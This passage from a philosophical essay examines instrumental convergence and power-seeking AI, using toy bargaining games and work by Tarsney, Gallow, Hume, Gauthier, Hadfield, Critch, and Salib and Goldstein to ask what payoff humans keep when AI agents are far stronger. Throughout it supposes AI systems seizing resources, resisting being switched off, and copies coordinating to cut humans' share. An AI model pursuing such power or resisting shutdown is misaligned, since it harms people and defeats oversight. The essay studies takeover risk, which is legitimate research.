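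Such an agent is more likely to choose one position over another if it allows everything the other does and more. If a position widens the agent's possibilities in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent chooses it with probability 1. Survival roughly fits this pattern, because a surviving agent could do nothing and get much the same result as if it had been destroyed.

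But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking by power can predict them all. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In the first position, an agent can rule out any one outcome and leave the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2 and leave each of the others at 1/6. An agent that dislikes only one outcome prefers the first position, where it can rule that outcome out, while an agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, where its chance of getting it is 1/2 instead of 1/3. We can't say which position a random agent would choose without knowing which kind of agent is more common. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence is most informative about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, and may not be very informative about agents surrounded by strong rivals.

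Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, is more sceptical. He also draws desires at random, but he lets an agent care about how it gets a result as well as the result itself. For example, an agent might want to calculate digits of π and also dislike pausing to seize resources. In a one-off choice, random desires are then equally likely to favour either of any two options.

Gallow finds three biases. Random agents are somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, acts that lead to more choices later, and, in many decisions, acts that preserve their present desires. Suppose an agent is offered ten prizes in a fixed order and must take one. If its desires for the prizes are independent draws from the same distribution, it will pass up the first with probability 9/10. But the bias towards later choices doesn't always favour survival. If each round of Russian roulette leads to another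 decision and the safe option ends the game, a random agent may be more likely to play than to stay safe.

Gallow concludes that the convergence thesis is "mostly false". He also warns against inferring that agents will pursue whatever would be useful to them. Most people would find a billion dollars useful, but few try to become billionaires, because of the time it takes and the risk of failure. This is a fair objection to arguments from random goals alone. It is less reassuring about a system that could take control of resources quickly while giving up little, though Gallow replies that we can't judge how much an agent would be giving up without knowing what it wants.

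Other philosophers object to different steps. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems establish a version of instrumental convergence strong enough to support the prediction of catastrophe. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes even goal preservation, which Gallow thinks is the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require it. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what promoting a goal means, and finds fault with the existing accounts. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne sympathise with a more modest objection, that an agent may want power without wanting it enough to destroy everyone else. States, for example, seek power but don't usually try to destroy every competitor.

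### How the two arguments differ

Suppose instrumental convergence is true in its strongest form. An AI system's final goal is to give the human a whole number h from 0 to 10, with each value equally likely, and it seeks power first whatever h is. Observing power-seeking then reveals nothing about h, so all 3.46 bits of uncertainty remain. The orthogonality thesis rules out no goals, so the argument doesn't guarantee the human more than 0.

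A shared concept of enforcement also leaves open whom the agents protect, but an equilibrium has to satisfy every player. If a human can secure a payoff of 5 on their own, what is left open falls to 2.58 bits, whatever the strong agents want. But a human who can secure nothing is no better off than under instrumental convergence.

Power-seeking can also destroy the floor, because the human who can leave is safe only while there is somewhere to go, and an agent that took control of the land would remove that option. Tarsney notes that one agent's power need not come at another's expense. If a group of friends orders a pizza and each would go along with anyone's suggestion, each of them has complete power over the toppings. But when agents want different things and won't defer to one another, one agent's gain in power is at least partly another's loss.

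Rivalry between strong agents doesn't automatically help humans. In the three-player game, the two strong agents are equally powerful and neither has close to absolute power over the other, but together they have complete power over a human who can't leave.

### Hume and Gauthier on unequal power

David Hume described much the same situation in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He imagined rational creatures living among people but so much weaker that they could never "make us feel the effects of their resentment". He thought people should treat such creatures gently out of humanity but would owe them no justice, and that the creatures could hold no property. In his view, justice exists because it is useful to people who need one another to show restraint, and nobody would need these creatures to show it.

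The human with a floor of 0 is in the position of Hume's weaker creatures and can't enforce "gentle usage", so it would have to come from the strong agents' goals. One of Hume's examples is discouraging. He wrote that Europeans' superiority over the peoples of the Americas had tempted them to imagine themselves in the stronger position, and that they had thrown off the restraints of justice and even of humanity. He was more hopeful about women, who he thought could usually break up the "confederacy" of men and share in its privileges. In the game, a weaker player can sometimes gain by dividing the stronger ones.

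David Gauthier developed a bargaining version of this idea in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). In his theory, rational people accept moral constraints because everyone gains from agreeing to them, and they share the gains according to how much each has to concede. Suppose a human can produce 2 alone, an AI system can produce 4 alone, and together they can produce 10. Cooperation adds 4, which Gauthier's rule divides equally in a simple case like this one, so the human gets 4 and the AI system 6. An observer who knew these figures would have no uncertainty about the human's payoff, because the rule selects one convention from all those above the floor.

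If the AI system could produce 8 alone and joint output stayed at 10, cooperation would add nothing and the human would be left with 2. Gauthier accepted the implication for those who can contribute nothing, writing that animals and some severely disabled people "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality".

He did add a rule that nobody may improve their own position by making another person worse off before the bargaining begins, so the AI system couldn't first burn the human's crops to reduce the 2 to 0. One of his reasons was that a person who agreed under coercion would have no reason to comply once the coercion ended. That is a good reason not to coerce people whose compliance one needs, but it gives a strong agent much less reason to spare someone whose compliance is of no use to it.

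Allen Buchanan replied in 1990 that whether a person can contribute depends partly on which form of cooperation a society chooses. People who can't read contribute less in an economy based on paperwork than in one based on farming. A theory that rewards only contributors therefore can't settle who deserves inclusion until someone has chosen the form of cooperation, and that choice is also a question of justice. The point applies to an economy in which AI systems or their makers decide which tasks remain for people.

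Peter Vanderschraaf argued in *Justice as Mutual Advantage and the Vulnerable* (2011) that a system of mutual advantage need not exclude people who can't contribute. Contributors can follow a convention that includes non-contributors, and enforce it against one another. In the three-player game, for example, the human contributes nothing and still gets 10 in one of the conventions. Vanderschraaf's argument refutes the claim that the weak must get nothing, but it doesn't show that strong agents would choose a convention that includes them.

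### Would strong agents punish on humans' behalf?

Like third parties in most human societies, AI agents might punish harm done to others, including humans, even when this lowers their own payoffs. Suppose being kind to the human reduces each strong agent's payoff by k per round. An agent that defects and names 0 gets 5 once and then 1 in every later round, so kindness is an equilibrium if δ is at least (2 + k)/4. The same formula applies to the harsh convention, where k is the payoff lost by being harsh. At k = 1, agents with a δ of 0.75 or more could protect the human indefinitely.

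If a convention of kindness to the human leaves both agents worse off, they would gain by agreeing to abandon it, and the human couldn't prevent that. Such a convention is therefore less secure than one that requires no sacrifice from the agents, even though both are equilibria.

People also have reasons to protect the weak that strong AI agents might lack. *Alignment is social* (Hadfield, 2025) describes a rule among hunter-gatherers that anyone in camp when there is food gets to eat, including people who did nothing to collect it. Hunters have a reason to support this rule because one who shares today may come home with nothing tomorrow. An AI agent would have a similar reason only if it might later depend on the same rule, for instance after more capable systems had overtaken it.

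The costless version of the game suggests a different reason. For the strong agents, h is a pointless rule like those discussed earlier, so enforcing it could show newcomers who is willing to punish. AI agents could therefore have some use for a rule about humans, but "give humans 0" would work as well as "give humans 10".

Hadfield's main proposal is that an AI system should be able to enter an unfamiliar human community and work out what its members accept, as people can. She objects to building AI around a fixed list of preferences or a written constitution, because real norms depend on context and on institutions that settle disputes. Her group is testing whether language-model agents work out norms better if they pay special attention to what others punish. She expects punishment to be more informative than compliance, because punishment sustains the norms.

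An agent with this skill could learn h from the behavior of either strong agent, and would learn a value of 0 as easily as a value of 10. The skill protects people if the community the agent joins punishes harm to people. Hadfield has human communities in mind, where this is largely true. If AI agents came to do most of the punishing, newcomers with the same skill would learn the AI agents' rules.

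Andrew Critch's essay *Acausal normalcy* (2023) offers a more general reason for hope. It considers agents that can't communicate but can reason about what others like them would do. Critch expects these agents to favour norms that many different kinds of agents could accept, and thinks those norms are likely to include respect for boundaries. *«Boundaries», Part 1*, another of Critch's essays, calls boundaries a missing concept in game theory and bargaining theory that might help specify how rational agents behave in groups.

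If Critch is right, some conventions are more likely than others, but the human's lowest possible payoff is still 0. Suppose respecting the human's boundary means a payoff of at least 5, and Critch's argument raises an observer's probability of such a convention from 6/11 to 0.8. Suppose also that the conventions that respect the boundary remain equally likely among themselves, as do those that don't. The human's expected payoff then rises from 5 to 6.4, but the observer still has 3.25 bits of uncertainty about the convention, and the human gets 0 with probability 0.04. The strong agents would also have to recognise the human as something with a boundary. The Europeans Hume described had elaborate rules about one another's territory but didn't extend them to the people they conquered.

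### Trade and the right to make contracts

People might do better by making themselves useful. Salib and Goldstein propose that the law should let AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue for damages. Without such rights, they argue, humans and AI systems are in a prisoner's dilemma in which each side's best strategy is to disempower the other. A legal promise not to switch AI systems off wouldn't solve this, because humans couldn't credibly commit to keeping it as AI capabilities grew, and because it would help AI systems roughly as much as it harmed humans.

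Trade benefits both humans and powerful agents, and a war would end it. In Salib and Goldstein's model, contract rights turn the prisoner's dilemma into a game with two equilibria, lasting peace and mutual attack, and peace is far better for both sides. Each side still has to trust the other to choose peace, because neither wants to be the only one that does. Salib and Goldstein think the law could help by giving both sides a visible sign of what to expect.

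They illustrate how conflict wastes resources with a war that would destroy 20% of all resources and that each side has an even chance of winning. Each side expects 40% from fighting, so both can do better by agreeing on a division. We can extend the example to unequal sides by supposing that resources are worth 10 and AI systems win with probability p. Fighting gives humans 8(1 − p) on average and AI systems 8p, so a peaceful division must give humans between 8(1 − p) and 10 − 8p for neither side to do worse than by fighting.

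At p = 0.5, humans get between 4 and 6. At p = 0.9, they get between 0.8 and 2.8, and at p = 1, between 0 and 2. The range is always 2 wide because the war would destroy 2. If trade adds another 10 to peacetime resources, the maximum humans could get rises by 10, but the minimum stays the same. Trade gives AI systems a strong reason to keep the peace, but even in peace they could take nearly all of the gains.

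Salib and Goldstein accept that their argument fails at the limit of AI power. An AI system that could win a war without risk or damage to its resources would have nothing to fear from one. If it also had unlimited time, energy and computing power, it would have no use for human work. Short of that, a system that is better than people at everything can still gain by leaving less valuable tasks to them, because its own time is worth more elsewhere. But if the system is short of something that people need to live, such as energy, the resources needed to keep people alive could be worth more to it than their work.

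Some of their proposals would increase what humans can secure or threaten. The law could forbid AI systems from getting better at tasks where people still have an advantage, which would keep human work valuable. Humans could also build an emergency system that would cripple the production of advanced chips, harming AI systems much more than people. In the three-player game, this is a large L. If the system were automatic, people would not have to decide whether to carry out a threat that also hurts them.

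Salib and Goldstein also oppose giving AI systems a right to reproduce, partly because the incentives for peace could fail if AI systems coordinated easily with many copies of themselves. In the earlier bargaining example, such coordination would also lower the human's share. If two rival AI systems could each produce 4 alone and 10 with the human's help, each would rather give the human anything up to 6 than lose the human to the other, and competition would push the human's share close to 6. Two copies with the same goal have no reason to bid against each other, so they could offer the human little more than 2, which is what the human could produce alone.
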